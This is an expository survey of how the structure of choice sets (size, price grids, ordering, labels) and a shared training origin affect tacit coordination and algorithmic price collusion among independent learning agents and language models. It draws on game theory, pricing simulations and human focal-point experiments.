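# How the structure of the action space affects tacit coordination between independent AI agents

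## What tacit coordination is and which features of a choice set matter

Tacit coordination occurs when agents reach compatible choices without communicating or agreeing beforehand. Two friends who lose each other in a large shop and both walk to the main entrance have coordinated tacitly, as have two rival shops that keep their prices high without discussing it. The subject matters for artificial intelligence because firms now let software set prices and language models increasingly act as agents that deal with other agents. Three things might help such agents coordinate: a short list of discrete options, an option that stands out, and a common origin in training. How much each one helps depends on the kind of problem the agents face, which is very different for the two friends than for the two shops.

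### A shared number and a shared price

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple version of the friends' problem. Two agents who cannot communicate each name a number from 1 to 100, and they win a prize only if the numbers match. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, 100 match, so agents who pick at random win 1% of the time. People often do better because they converge on numbers such as 1, 50 or 100.

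Game theorists call this a pure coordination game. Their main tool for predicting play is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. It helps little here because the game has 100 equilibria in which each player names a definite number, all with the same payoff. If both agents name 37, for example, neither gains by switching. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) proves that the only strategy that does not depend on the options' labels is to pick uniformly at random. With n options, the paper shows, this guarantees a success rate of 1/n, and no strategy guarantees more.

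To match more often than the 1/n expected from random choice among n options, players need a cue from outside the payoffs. The economist Thomas Schelling called an option that supplies this cue a focal point. Players expect each other to choose it because it stands out, not because it pays more. Salience is the degree to which an option stands out to a given player.

The two shops are in a different position, since each gains from the other's restraint but also gains by breaking its own. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simulated market that many later studies reuse. Each of two sellers pays 1 to make a unit, and a smooth formula in the two prices determines how many customers buy each product or neither. If each seller cares only about the current round, the equilibrium price is about 1.473. A monopolist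 that owned both products would charge about 1.925. Putting just these two prices into the demand formula gives the following profits per round.

| | Rival charges 1.925 | Rival charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 1.925** | 0.34 each | seller 0.12, rival 0.37 |
| **Seller charges 1.473** | seller 0.37, rival 0.12 | 0.22 each |

In a single round, a seller earns more at the lower price whatever its rival charges, so the only equilibrium is for both to charge the low price, even though both would earn more at the high one. When sellers meet repeatedly and can react to each other's last price, a seller that undercuts today may face low prices tomorrow, and that threat can make a high price an equilibrium too. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) study a market reduced to three prices and a memory of one round. Across all values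 of the discount factor (the weight a seller gives to future profit), they count 101 equilibria, and class 28 as competitive, 48 as partly collusive and 25 as fully collusive.

Matching numbers and sustaining high prices both involve several equilibria, but the players' interests differ. An agent that expects its partner to name 50 does best by naming 50 too. A price that stands out may help two sellers find the same high price, but it does not by itself stop either from undercutting the other. Good performance at matching numbers is therefore weak evidence that the same agents would sustain high prices. In some games, players want to agree but also have competing interests. In the Bargaining Table, which Aharon and colleagues also use, two players each assign every disk on a board to themselves or to the other player. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they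 disagree, both lose a fifth of its value.

Tacit collusion is tacit coordination between competitors on prices above the competitive level. Some economists, including Calvano and colleagues, reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment.

Coordinated divergence reverses the number game by rewarding players for making different choices. Players who pick at random from 100 numbers succeed 99 times in 100, so a long list helps them instead of hurting them.

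### Four features of an action space

An action space is the set of choices open to an agent. Its most obvious feature is its size. If two agents pick at random, cutting the options from 100 to 2 raises their chance of matching from 1% to 50%, even when no option stands out. Size also affects software that learns by trial and error, because a larger action space gives it more options to try.

The discreteness of a choice set is separate from the number of options in it. A seller free to charge any amount can undercut a rival by as little as it likes. On a price grid, a finite list of allowed prices, the smallest possible cut is the tick size, which is the gap between neighbouring prices. Two grids with the same number of prices can have different tick sizes if one covers a wider range.

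Options may also have an order, which the agent may or may not use. Among the numbers from 1 to 100, 1 and 100 stand out as the ends and 50 as the middle. If the hundred numerals had no order and no meaning to the agent, these cues would disappear, although the number of options would be the same. Of the cues that Aharon and colleagues take from earlier work on focal points, centrality and extremeness need this kind of arrangement, but uniqueness does not, since one red square stands out among blue ones in any order.

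The remaining feature is how the options are labelled. Renaming them changes the behaviour of language models, although it changes no payoff and so should have no effect on the classical view. In a coordination game called Cat & Dog, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT models chose the action "reveal" more often after the experimenters renamed the actions "red light" and "blue light".

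Cutting a continuous range into steps changes several of these features at once. In their version of the standard pricing market, Calvano and colleagues allow 15 equally spaced prices from about 1.43 to 1.97, instead of infinitely many. The smallest possible price cut is therefore about 0.039. The exact competitive price of 1.473 is no longer available, and the nearest grid prices are about 1.466 and 1.505. The demand formula implies that both of these are equilibria of the single-round game on this grid, whereas the continuous game has only one equilibrium. A learning method that stores its experience in a table also loses the order of the prices. For a person or a language model, some steps may stand out because they fall on round numbers.

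Refining the grid does not undo these changes one at a time. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) increased the number of prices from 15 to 200 while keeping the range and training time fixed, and sellers learned to charge lower prices. But each seller's table of experience also grew, from 3,375 entries to 8 million. With 2 million training steps, that means roughly 590 updates per entry on the coarse grid and one update for every four entries on the fine one. The experiment therefore varies tick size and practice together, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso favour lack of practice as the explanation.

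### How the simulated sellers learn

Most simulated sellers are independent learners, which learn from their own rewards without sharing parameters or exchanging messages. The most common method is Q-learning, which keeps an estimated value for each action in each situation, or state, and updates it by trial and error. In the standard market, the state is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the last round. Each seller can choose from 15 prices, so there are 225 states and each learner keeps 3,375 estimated values, one for each price in each state.

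A round goes as follows. The program looks up the current state and usually picks the price with the highest stored value. With some probability it picks a price at random instead, so as to gather experience, and this probability starts near one and shrinks towards zero. It then records its profit and revises the one entry it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next state)

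Here α is the learning rate, the weight on new experience, and δ is the discount factor. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old value is 6.00, the profit is 0.32 and the best value in the next state is 6.20. The bracket comes to 6.21, and the entry moves from 6.00 to about 6.03. Every other entry stays the same, which makes the method slow. Calvano and colleagues report that, at medium settings, their programs needed 850,000 rounds on average before their behaviour settled. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) also tests sellers with no memory, whose table has only one value per price. Such a seller cannot punish a rival's price cut, because its choice does not depend on what the rival did.

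The table does not record that a price of 1.47 is close to one of 1.51. A profitable round at one price gives the program no direct information about the price next to it, and reordering the columns would not affect the learning.

Actor-critic learning replaces Q-learning's table with two trained functions. The critic estimates how much profit a price will bring in a given state, and the actor is trained to choose prices with high estimates. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) uses neural networks for both. After each batch of experience, training moves the critic's estimates closer to the observed profits, then adjusts the actor to suit the revised critic. The actor outputs a spread of prices around a mean, and the training objective includes a term that keeps the spread from narrowing too soon. The spread replaces the occasional random choice in Q-learning. Because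 a network's estimates vary smoothly with price, a good result at 1.70 also raises the estimate at 1.71.

Comparing actor-critic sellers with Q-learning sellers cannot isolate the effect of discrete prices, because the two methods differ in other ways too. An actor-critic seller can charge any price in a range, but it also uses the order of prices, explores differently and learns from batches of past rounds rather than only the latest one. In both set-ups, the experimenter computes the competitive and monopoly prices beforehand and sets the price range from a little below the competitive price to a little above the monopoly price. A real firm would not have such a range in advance.

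### Three senses of common origin

Researchers who say agents were trained alike can mean different things. In co-training, agents learn while playing against each other, as in the pricing simulations of Calvano and colleagues, where each seller faces the same opponent until both sellers' strategies stop changing. Agents with a shared recipe use the same algorithm and settings but learn separately. Agents with a shared model or data come from the same trained model, as when two firms rent the same language model, or from models trained on largely the same data.

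Experimenters can measure the difference between co-training and a shared recipe by pairing agents from separate training runs, a test known as cross-play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this with Q-learning sellers after switching learning off. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, pairs that had trained together scored 0.669, while pairs of sellers from separate runs with the same recipe scored 0.134. In that market, most of the sellers' apparent skill at keeping prices high depended on being paired with the seller they had trained with.

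Agents that share a model are a different case. The language models that Ballestero and colleagues tested had no history of playing against each other in the experiment, and they answered each query with no memory of earlier ones. If two copies agree, they do so because of what both learned before the game began. The literature tends to conflate these cases. Ballestero and colleagues, for instance, cite the co-trained sellers of Calvano and colleagues as an example of coordination that can harm consumers. The example is a fair illustration of the harm, but it isn't evidence about two firms that use the same language model. Similarly, the failure of separately trained agents in cross-play doesn't show that copies of one model would fail.

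### Measuring agreement and high prices

The usual measure for matching tasks is the agreement rate, the probability that two independently drawn agents give the same answer. Aharon and colleagues and some others call it the coordination index. Suppose ten agents each name a number from 1 to 100, and six name 1, three name 50 and one names 100. Of the 90 ordered pairs of different agents, 6 × 5 agree on 1 and 3 × 2 agree on 50, so the agreement rate is 36/90, or 0.40. Interpreting this rate requires knowing the number of options, because 0.40 is well above the 0.01 expected from random choice among 100 numbers but below the 0.50 expected from random choice between heads and tails.

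Pricing studies use two other scales. The collusion index places the price between its competitive and monopoly levels, and the profit gain does the same for profit. In the replication by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, co-trained sellers charged 1.775 on average, so the collusion index is

(1.775 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473) = 0.67.

If both sellers charge 1.775, the demand formula gives each a profit of 0.3220, against 0.2229 at the competitive price and 0.3375 at the monopoly price. The profit gain is

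(0.3220 − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229) = 0.865.

The profit gain is higher than the collusion index at every price between the competitive and monopoly levels, because profit rises steeply as prices first increase above the competitive level and flattens out near the monopoly price. Eschenbaum and Meylahn report that a price halfway between the two levels has a profit gain of 0.70.

The terminology adds to the confusion, because Eschenbaum and Meylahn, like Conjeaud and colleagues, call the profit measure the "collusion index". The replication's 0.67 is on the price scale, while the 0.85 that Calvano and colleagues report for the same market is on the profit scale. The two results are nearly equal once converted to the same scale, but a reader who compared them directly might conclude that a fifth of the effect had disappeared.

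Small positive scores on either scale can arise without coordination. On the 15-price grid, two sellers that round the competitive price up to the next allowed step show a profit gain of about 12%, or a collusion index of about 7%.

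## Theory: labels, price steps and identical players

### Matching when no option stands out

Players who ignore the labels on n options match with probability 1/n, which is 0.1% for a thousand options. If they can instead name any real number between 0 and 1, the probability of an exact match is zero. It is zero only because the match must be exact, so this doesn't show that coordination needs a discrete list.

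Suppose instead that two numbers count as a match if they are no more than e apart. On a unit square with one player's number on each axis, the matches form a band along the diagonal. The two triangles outside the band have a combined area of (1 − e)², so random players match with probability

1 − (1 − e)² = 2e − e².

With e = 0.05 this is 0.0975, close to the rate for random choice from a list of ten. The two problems are equally hard when measured by the chance of matching that a player can guarantee. A player who picks at random among the ten numbers 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 has at least a one in ten chance of being within 0.05 of any number the partner names. No strategy guarantees more, because the partner might pick at random among ten numbers spaced 1/9 apart, and no single number is within 0.05 of two of those.

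A continuous range with this tolerance is therefore easier to match on than a discrete list of a thousand options. The difficulty of matching depends on how many outcomes the payoffs distinguish, not on whether the choices are discrete. Friends arranging to meet can usually tolerate a few metres or minutes of error, but sellers of identical products often have no such tolerance, because the cheaper one may take every customer however small the price difference.

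### Theories of focal points

*Focal points in experimental bargaining games* explains why it is useful for experimenters to change the labels while keeping the payoffs fixed. Players may choose an equal division of money because they like fairness, but they are much less likely to prefer one label to another for its own sake. If behaviour changes when only the labels change, the players are probably using the labels to coordinate.

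Michael Bacharach's variable frame theory explains how they might do this. In *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points* (Bacharach and Bernasconi, 1997), players choose rationally, but the game they play depends on what they notice. A player's frame is the set of attributes, such as colour or position, that the player thinks about. If two options share every attribute in the frame, the player can't tell them apart and can only pick between them at random.

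In one game, two players choose from ten blocks, one red and nine blue, and win if they choose the same block. Players who don't think about colour have only one option, "pick a block", and match one time in ten. Players who notice colour have two options, "pick the red block" and "pick a blue block". If both pick red, they always match, and if both pick a blue block, they match one time in nine. The theory adds the principle of payoff dominance, under which players should choose an equilibrium that is better for both of them, so players who notice colour pick red.

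Frames can also differ between players. Suppose two blocks are red and eight are blue, and one of the blue blocks has an odd grain. Everyone notices colour, but only a fraction v of players notice the grain. Players who see only colour pick a red block and match half the time when they meet someone who does the same. Those who notice the grain could all pick the odd block instead, and each would then succeed with probability v. Payoff dominance favours the odd block only if v is above one half. A unique option can therefore be a poor focal point if too few players notice it.

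Bacharach and Bernasconi's experiment confirmed most of the theory's claims. But the theory doesn't explain which attributes will come to mind, so researchers have to find that out separately to predict behaviour. It also doesn't explain payoff dominance, which doesn't follow from individual rationality. In the game with one red block, a player who expects the partner to pick a blue block at random does best to pick a blue one too, which wins one time in nine, while red never wins. Picking blue is therefore an equilibrium, though a bad one for both players.

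Team reasoning, on which Bacharach also worked, is an attempt to justify payoff dominance. Each player asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what the other will do?", finds the best pair of choices and plays their part in it. Larrouy (2023), in *Bacharach*, treats both theories as ways of bringing Schelling's ideas into formal game theory. Team reasoning explains why choosing red seems obviously right. It explains less well when people start to think as a team, and it offers limited help to rival sellers, who still gain by undercutting unless they act for the pair.

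Level-k reasoning keeps the assumption that individuals make best replies but drops the assumption that their expectations are consistent with each other. A level-0 player picks without thinking about the partner, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. One step of reasoning can turn a fairly weak tendency at level 0 into complete agreement at level 1. For example, if 20% of level-0 players name the number 7 and every other number is less popular, all level-1 players name 7 and always match each other.

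The theory's weakness is that its predictions depend on how level-0 players are assumed to choose. If they pick uniformly at random, every reply is equally good and the theory predicts nothing. Bacharach and Stahl (1997) tried to solve this problem by combining the two approaches, using frames to define the options and levels to model the reasoning.

Level-k reasoning also implies that players who want to match will converge on whatever people tend to pick when they have no reason to match. Ballestero and colleagues, following earlier work on people, call this secondary salience. They contrast it with Schelling salience, where a player looks for a rule that singles out one answer. For example, "the smallest positive whole number" singles out 1, even if few people would name 1 spontaneously. A level-k account that starts from spontaneous choices can't easily explain Schelling salience. Language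 models seem to show it, since their most common number changed when Ballestero and colleagues gave them a reason to match.

All these theories assume that players can describe the options in the same way. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) analyzes repeated games in which players have no common names for their actions but see the outcome of each round. Players experiment until some outcome gives them a precedent to follow. With two options, they pick at random until they match, then repeat the choice that worked. After a mismatch, they match in the next round only if exactly one of them switches, so each does best to switch with probability one half. The first match takes two rounds on average.

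With three options, players are less likely to match in the first round, but a mismatch leaves exactly one option that neither has tried, and both can choose it in the second round. The first match then takes 1.67 rounds on average, so the longer list is quicker. This is a good account of how a convention can start by accident and persist, but it can't explain success in a game played once. It also implies that a precedent doesn't help a player who hasn't seen it, which is one reason to expect trouble in cross-play.

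### Players that are alike

Agents with a common origin may agree without reasoning about labels at all. Ballestero and colleagues describe an algorithmic player as a function that takes an input, such as a prompt, and returns a probability for each option. If one player's probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the other's are q₁ to qₙ, and the two draw independently, their agreement rate is the inner product

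p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ.

If success pays 1, each player's expected payoff is the agreement rate in a matching game and 1 minus the agreement rate in coordinated divergence.

If a program chooses among three options with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, two copies of it pick the same option with probability 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66, about twice the rate for random choice. A partner that prefers a different option just as strongly, (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), matches the program only 17% of the time. If the task is to make different choices, the two copies succeed 34% of the time, compared with 67% for two players picking at random.

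The extreme case is a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input. Ballestero and colleagues prove that two users who run the same deterministic program on the same input get the highest possible payoff in matching games and the lowest possible payoff in coordinated divergence, because they always choose the same option. This holds for any number of options, even if no option stands out to anyone else.

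A program that picks uniformly at random from n options agrees with its own copy only 1/n of the time. Two copies of a deterministic program can also choose differently if their inputs differ. For example, the program may respond differently to a prompt containing the words "seller A" than to one containing "seller B", and a designer could use this to make the copies diverge.

A program can also coordinate better with a different program than with its own copy. The program with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) agrees with its copy 66% of the time, but it would agree 80% of the time with a program that always picked the first option. High agreement requires both players to choose the same option with high probability. A common origin makes it likely that they prefer the same option, but it doesn't make that preference strong.

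Ballestero and colleagues use a hiring example to show how too much agreement can be harmful. Half of all job seekers are highly productive, and each of two firms can hire a quarter of all job seekers. Each firm's software examines either CVs or letters, which are equally informative. If both programs examine the same source, they make the same mistakes, and 69% of each firm's recruits are highly productive. If they examine different sources, 73% are. Identical deterministic programs with identical inputs always examine the same source, so they can't reach the better outcome.

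Knowing that they are alike can change what players gain by cheating. The effects discussed so far don't require this knowledge. *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) studies games in which each side submits a program that can base its choice on a single number measuring how different the two programs are.

In the pricing example, the two shops earn 0.34 each if both charge the high price and 0.22 each if both charge the low one. Suppose each submits a program that charges the high price if the other program is almost the same as itself, and the low price otherwise. Both then charge the high price. If one shop instead submits a program that always charges the low price, the programs no longer match, so the other shop also charges the low price and the first earns 0.22 instead of 0.34. Charging the high price is therefore an equilibrium even if the shops meet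 only once.

This depends on a reliable measure of difference. A player who cheats undetected earns 0.37, so cheating is worthwhile if the chance of escaping detection is above about 80%. Similarity makes the high price possible but doesn't guarantee that players choose it, because always charging the low price remains an equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the single number supports the same cooperative outcomes as letting each program read the other's code. They also show that simple machine-learning methods can learn to cooperate this way.

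Two firms that rent the same language model don't automatically satisfy these conditions, because a firm can know that its rival uses the same model without knowing what instructions the rival gave it. Either firm could tell its copy to undercut the other, and the rival might not find out until it saw the price.

### What a price step does to the incentive to undercut

Price steps affect incentives even when the sellers have nothing in common. Suppose two sellers with no costs offer the same product to one buyer, who will pay up to 10. The buyer takes the lower price, and the sellers split the sale if their prices are equal. The allowed prices are 0, k, 2k and so on up to 10, where k is the tick size.

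If both sellers charge p, each earns p/2. A seller that undercuts by one step gets the whole sale and earns p − k. Neither gains by undercutting if p/2 ≥ p − k, which means p ≤ 2k. Raising the price never helps, because it loses the sale. The single-round equilibria are therefore both sellers charging 0, both charging k, and both charging 2k. The equilibrium at 2k is fragile because a seller earns k there whether it undercuts or not.

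Unequal prices can't be an equilibrium. If the lower price is above 0, the seller with the higher price would gain by matching it, and if the lower price is 0, the seller charging it would gain by raising its price. When prices are continuous, the only equilibrium is for both sellers to charge 0.

A coarse grid thus lets sellers earn a profit without any threat of punishment. With a tick of 1, both can charge 2, and neither gains by undercutting. But they also face a matching problem, because if one charges 1 and the other 2, the one charging 2 earns nothing. A focal point can help here, because once both sellers expect a price of 2k, neither has a reason to leave it. It can't do the same at a price of 10, where each would gain by undercutting.

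To sustain a price of 10, the sellers need repetition. Suppose they meet in every round, have a discount factor of δ, and respond to any undercutting by charging 0 forever. A seller that keeps to 10 earns 5 per round, worth 5/(1 − δ) in total. The best way to cheat is to undercut by one step, which earns 10 − k once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to 10 is at least as good if

5/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 − k, or δ ≥ (5 − k)/(10 − k).

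As k approaches 0, the sellers need a δ of at least 0.50. They need at least 0.44 when k = 1 and 0.375 when k = 2. A coarser grid makes the high price easier to sustain because a seller who cheats has to cut the price by more to win the sale. At k = 5 the requirement falls to zero, because a price of 10 then equals 2k and is already an equilibrium of a single round.

The size of this effect depends on how the sellers punish. They could instead revert to k or 2k, which are also single-round equilibria, but the punished seller would then still make some profit. Repeating the calculation gives the following minimum values of δ.

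| Tick size | Single-round equilibria | Revert to 0 | Revert to k | Revert to 2k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | close to 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4 | 0.375 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

If sellers revert to 2k, the tick size makes no difference. A coarser grid reduces the gain from cheating, but it also softens the punishment by exactly enough to offset this. The usual argument that large ticks help sellers collude therefore depends on sellers punishing cheating harshly.

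The argument about ticks also assumes that the cheaper seller takes the whole market. In the standard market of Calvano and colleagues, the products differ and a tiny price cut attracts only a few customers. If one seller charges the monopoly price of 1.925, the demand formula implies that its rival earns most in that round by charging about 1.66, nearly seven steps lower on the 15-price grid. The tick size therefore hardly limits the temptation to cheat. The argument fits stock exchanges, where sellers offer the same security, better than it fits most shops.

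### Which equilibrium learning programs reach

An equilibrium is an outcome that sellers could sustain, but learning programs may never find it. Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, study both questions for market makers, the firms that continuously quote prices at which they will trade a security. In their model, each market maker offers to sell at a distance a above the security's mid-price, on a grid from 0 to 2 with tick size ϑ. The lowest offer usually wins the trade, but random delays mean that it doesn't always do so. The probability that market maker i wins is

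exp(−μaᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−μaⱼ),

where a larger μ gives a bigger advantage to the lowest offer.

With two market makers and continuous prices, the only equilibrium is for both to offer 2/μ, provided μ is above 1. On a grid, Cartea and colleagues show that a shared offer a is an equilibrium if

2ϑ/(exp(μϑ) − 1) ≤ a ≤ 2ϑ/(1 − exp(−μϑ)).

The two bounds are always two ticks apart. As μ grows and the lowest offer becomes certain to win, they approach 0 and 2ϑ, the range in the simple market with one buyer. As the tick shrinks, both bounds converge to the continuous equilibrium. With μ = 2 that equilibrium is 1, and the formula gives these results.

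| Tick size | Range of equilibrium offers | Offers on the grid within the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 to 2.313 | 1 and 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.582 to 1.582 | 1 and 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.903 to 1.103 | 1 and 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.951 to 1.051 | 1 and 1.05 |

Every row has two equilibria, so a finer grid doesn't remove the need to select one, but it makes the choice less important because the worst equilibrium for traders gets closer to the competitive one. The highest equilibrium may not fall every time the tick does, since it depends on which prices lie on the grid, but its upper bound falls steadily.

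Cartea and colleagues work out which equilibrium the programs reach by having each one learn in very small steps, so that random fluctuations average out and differential equations describe the path of learning. Each program has data only on its own profits, not on its rivals' prices, and keeps no record of past rounds.

Two of the learning rules work directly on the probability of choosing each price. Cross learning raises the probability of the price just used in proportion to the profit it earned. EXP3 is similar but gives extra weight to profits from rarely used prices. Both follow the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

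change in a price's probability = its probability × (its expected profit − the average expected profit).

Two other rules are variants of Q-learning. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning makes larger updates to the estimated values of prices it seldom uses. Synchronous Q-learning updates the estimated value of every price in every round by calculating what each would have earned, which requires knowledge of how the market works. Both variants follow the replicator equation with an added term for exploration. Cartea and colleagues conclude that all four rules end at a single-round equilibrium in which each player makes a definite choice, as long as the Q-learning variants explore very little.

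The proof supports a narrower conclusion than this one. It relies on a quantity that always rises during learning, and this works only if both players get the same payoff from every outcome, as they do when matching numbers. Cartea and colleagues apply the proof to symmetric games in general, but rock-paper-scissors is symmetric and has no equilibrium in pure strategies. The proof does work with two prices, because subtracting constants from the payoffs makes them the same for both players without changing the replicator equation. With more than two prices, the evidence for convergence comes from the paper's simulations, which used 1,000 random starting points for each price on the grid.

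The case of two prices also shows how the starting point determines which equilibrium the programs reach. With μ = 2 and a tick of 1, the possible offers are 1 and 2. Offering 1 is more profitable if the rival offers 1 with a probability above about 31%. Otherwise, offering 2 is more profitable. Most starting points therefore lead to the lower offer. Cartea and colleagues put the share at 76% under the replicator equation and 77% with the exploration term. From the remaining quarter or so, the sellers end up at double the competitive price.

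### Why ordinary Q-learning can get stuck

Ordinary Q-learning updates only the stored value of the price it has just used, and this can prevent it from reaching any equilibrium. Suppose, in the same two-price market, that the rival always offers 1. Offering 1 as well would earn 0.50 on average, and offering 2 would earn 0.24. If the program starts with stored values of 0.1 for offering 1 and 0.2 for offering 2, and never explores, it offers 2. The stored value for 2 then rises towards 0.24 while the value for 1 stays at 0.1, so the program never switches to the offer that would earn about twice as much.

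Cartea and colleagues use this mechanism to prove that two Q-learning programs without exploration can settle on different prices even though one of them is not making its best reply. This happened often in their simulations, and prices were frequently above the highest single-round equilibrium. *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (2022) reports that high spreads could be the most likely outcome among Q-learning dealers that also risk holding unsold stock, even when the lowest spread was the only equilibrium.

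The proof assumes no exploration, whereas programs in pricing simulations usually explore a lot at first. Early exploration makes a program less likely to get stuck, but a value it learned while its rival was exploring may be badly out of date once the rival has settled.

These high prices don't depend on threats. A program stuck on one price won't retaliate if its rival changes its price, so the rival could often increase its profit without risk. Researchers disagree about whether to call even the more orderly outcomes collusion. Cartea and colleagues use the term whenever programs reach an equilibrium above the most competitive one. They argue that gradual learning acts as reward and punishment, since a program whose rival starts to undercut will slowly learn to undercut too.

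Chang (2025) takes a stricter view in his thesis *Algorithmic Collusion*, arguing that programs which learn only single-round strategies cannot learn to collude because they cannot punish a rival. Perhaps for this reason, the earlier paper is now titled *Algorithms and Supracompetitive Prices in Electronic Markets*, according to Chang's list of *Research Interests*.

Chang proves a more worrying result for programs with memory that can see each other's past actions in repeated potential games, a class that includes some standard models of competition between firms. If the programs remember enough rounds, care enough about the future and make few enough mistakes, they have some chance of learning strategies, including credible punishments, that produce almost any pattern of average profits in which each player gets at least what it could secure alone. The theorem establishes only that this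 probability is above zero, and it applies to competitive outcomes as well as collusive ones, so a regulator can't use it to predict how often prices will be high.

### Smaller ticks, lower prices and slower learning

A coarse price grid can raise prices without any coordination. Cartea and colleagues separate this effect from collusion by dividing the final price into the continuous equilibrium price, the gap between that and the lowest equilibrium on the grid, and any further amount from settling on a higher equilibrium. With μ = 2 and a tick of 2, for example, market makers can offer only 0 or 2. Offering 0 earns nothing, so both offer 2. This is double the continuous price, but the entire excess comes from the grid. With a tick of 1, offering 1 is also an equilibrium, so if both still offer 2, the excess counts as tacit collusion.

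The distinction explains why, in the simulations of Cartea and colleagues, a smaller tick made programs more likely to settle above the lowest equilibrium but reduced the profit they made by doing so. Fine grids therefore look harmful if we count how often programs collude, but helpful if we measure the cost to traders. The upper bound limits that cost for the rules that reach single-round equilibria, but not for ordinary Q-learning, which can settle above the bound.

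Cartea and colleagues also find that smaller ticks slow down learning. The replicator equation may explain this, because a price gains probability in proportion to its profit advantage, and neighbouring prices on a fine grid earn almost the same. Suppose μ = 2 and both market makers offer 1.5, so each earns 0.75. Undercutting by one step raises a seller's expected profit by 0.020 if the tick is 0.1, but by only 0.0025 if the tick is 0.01. With the smaller tick, the incentive to move one step is about eight times weaker, and there are ten times as many steps between 1.5 and the competitive price. Cartea and colleagues suggest that the drawbacks of slow learning may eventually outweigh the benefit of a finer grid.

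Another class of learning rules gives a firmer guarantee about the final price. Onger and Foscari (2026), in *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making*, study firms that quote both a buying and a selling price. Their programs have no internal regret: in the long run, no rule of the form "whenever you quoted x, quote y instead" would have noticeably raised their average profit. A Q-learning program stuck on a bad price does have internal regret. Onger and Foscari prove that, under a condition on how the security's value varies, the average quotes of no-internal-regret programs approach the continuous equilibrium range as the tick size goes to zero. Market makers earn no expected profit in those equilibria.

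Even then, the gap between buying and selling prices can be large. If the security's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the model's equilibrium quotes are 0.25 and 0.75. Halving the range of possible values halves the gap, because market makers need less protection against trading at a bad price. A wide gap in a volatile market is therefore consistent with full competition, and judging collusion by the gap alone could easily mislead an investigator.

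## Experiments with people

### Schelling's questions

Schelling informally tested his idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) by asking people coordination questions and counting their answers. Asked to name heads or tails and match an unseen partner, 36 people named heads and 6 named tails. Two people drawn from that group agree with probability 0.75, compared with 0.50 for random choice.

Schelling also asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two had not agreed on a place or time. More than half chose Grand Central Station (under the clock, in the American Economic Association's retelling), and nearly all chose noon. Schelling suspected that people chose the station because he had found them in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York end there.

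In a third question, two people each claimed part of $100 and received what they claimed only if the total was no more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed exactly $50. They could have claimed any amount to the cent, and every pair of claims that adds up to $100 is an equilibrium, so people don't need a short list of options to coordinate. But they may have chosen $50 because it was fair.

### Separating habit from strategy

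People can give matching answers without thinking about their partners. If most people say "heads" when asked about a coin, they will match out of habit. In *The Nature of Salience* (1994), Mehta, Starmer and Sugden separated habit from strategy by putting the same open questions to two groups. The 88 people in one group could give any answer they liked, while the 90 in the other earned money by matching a partner. These were the most common answers to four of the questions.

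| Question | Free choice | Trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| A day of the year | 25 December, 6% | 25 December, 44% |
| A boy's name | John, 9% | John, 50% |
| A colour | blue, 39% | red, 59% |
| A number | 7, 11% | 1, 40% |

Matches among the 40 people who named Christmas Day are enough to give an agreement rate of 0.19, about 70 times the rate for random choice among 365 dates. Habit explains little of this, since only five people in the other group named that date.

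The answers about numbers are hard to explain with level-k reasoning, which predicts that people trying to match will name 7, the most popular free choice. Those who named 1 may have been looking for a rule that singles out one number, but they may also have wrongly believed that 1 was the most popular free choice. Ballestero and colleagues, who modelled their experiment on this 1994 study, point out that it could not distinguish these two kinds of reasoning.

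Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (2010) dealt with this by measuring what people believed about free choices. They tested around 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 multiple-choice questions in each city. Aharon and colleagues later gave these questions to language models. In three separate tasks, participants picked any option, guessed what a picker had chosen, and tried to choose the same option as someone who was also trying to match them. If people reason one step ahead from free choices, their answers in the matching task should resemble their guesses.

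The results differed between Amsterdam and Nottingham. *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024) describes two of the questions. In Amsterdam, the options were Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Only 17% guessed that a picker had chosen Mannheim, the one city that isn't a capital, but 44% chose it when they were trying to match. This difference is hard to explain by guesses about habit and fits team reasoning better. In Nottingham, the options were Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome. Paris was the most common answer both when people guessed what a picker had chosen (51%) and when they tried to match (61%), as level-k reasoning would predict. The matching percentages imply agreement rates of at least about 0.25 for the Amsterdam question and 0.40 for the Nottingham one, compared with 0.20 for random choice among five options.

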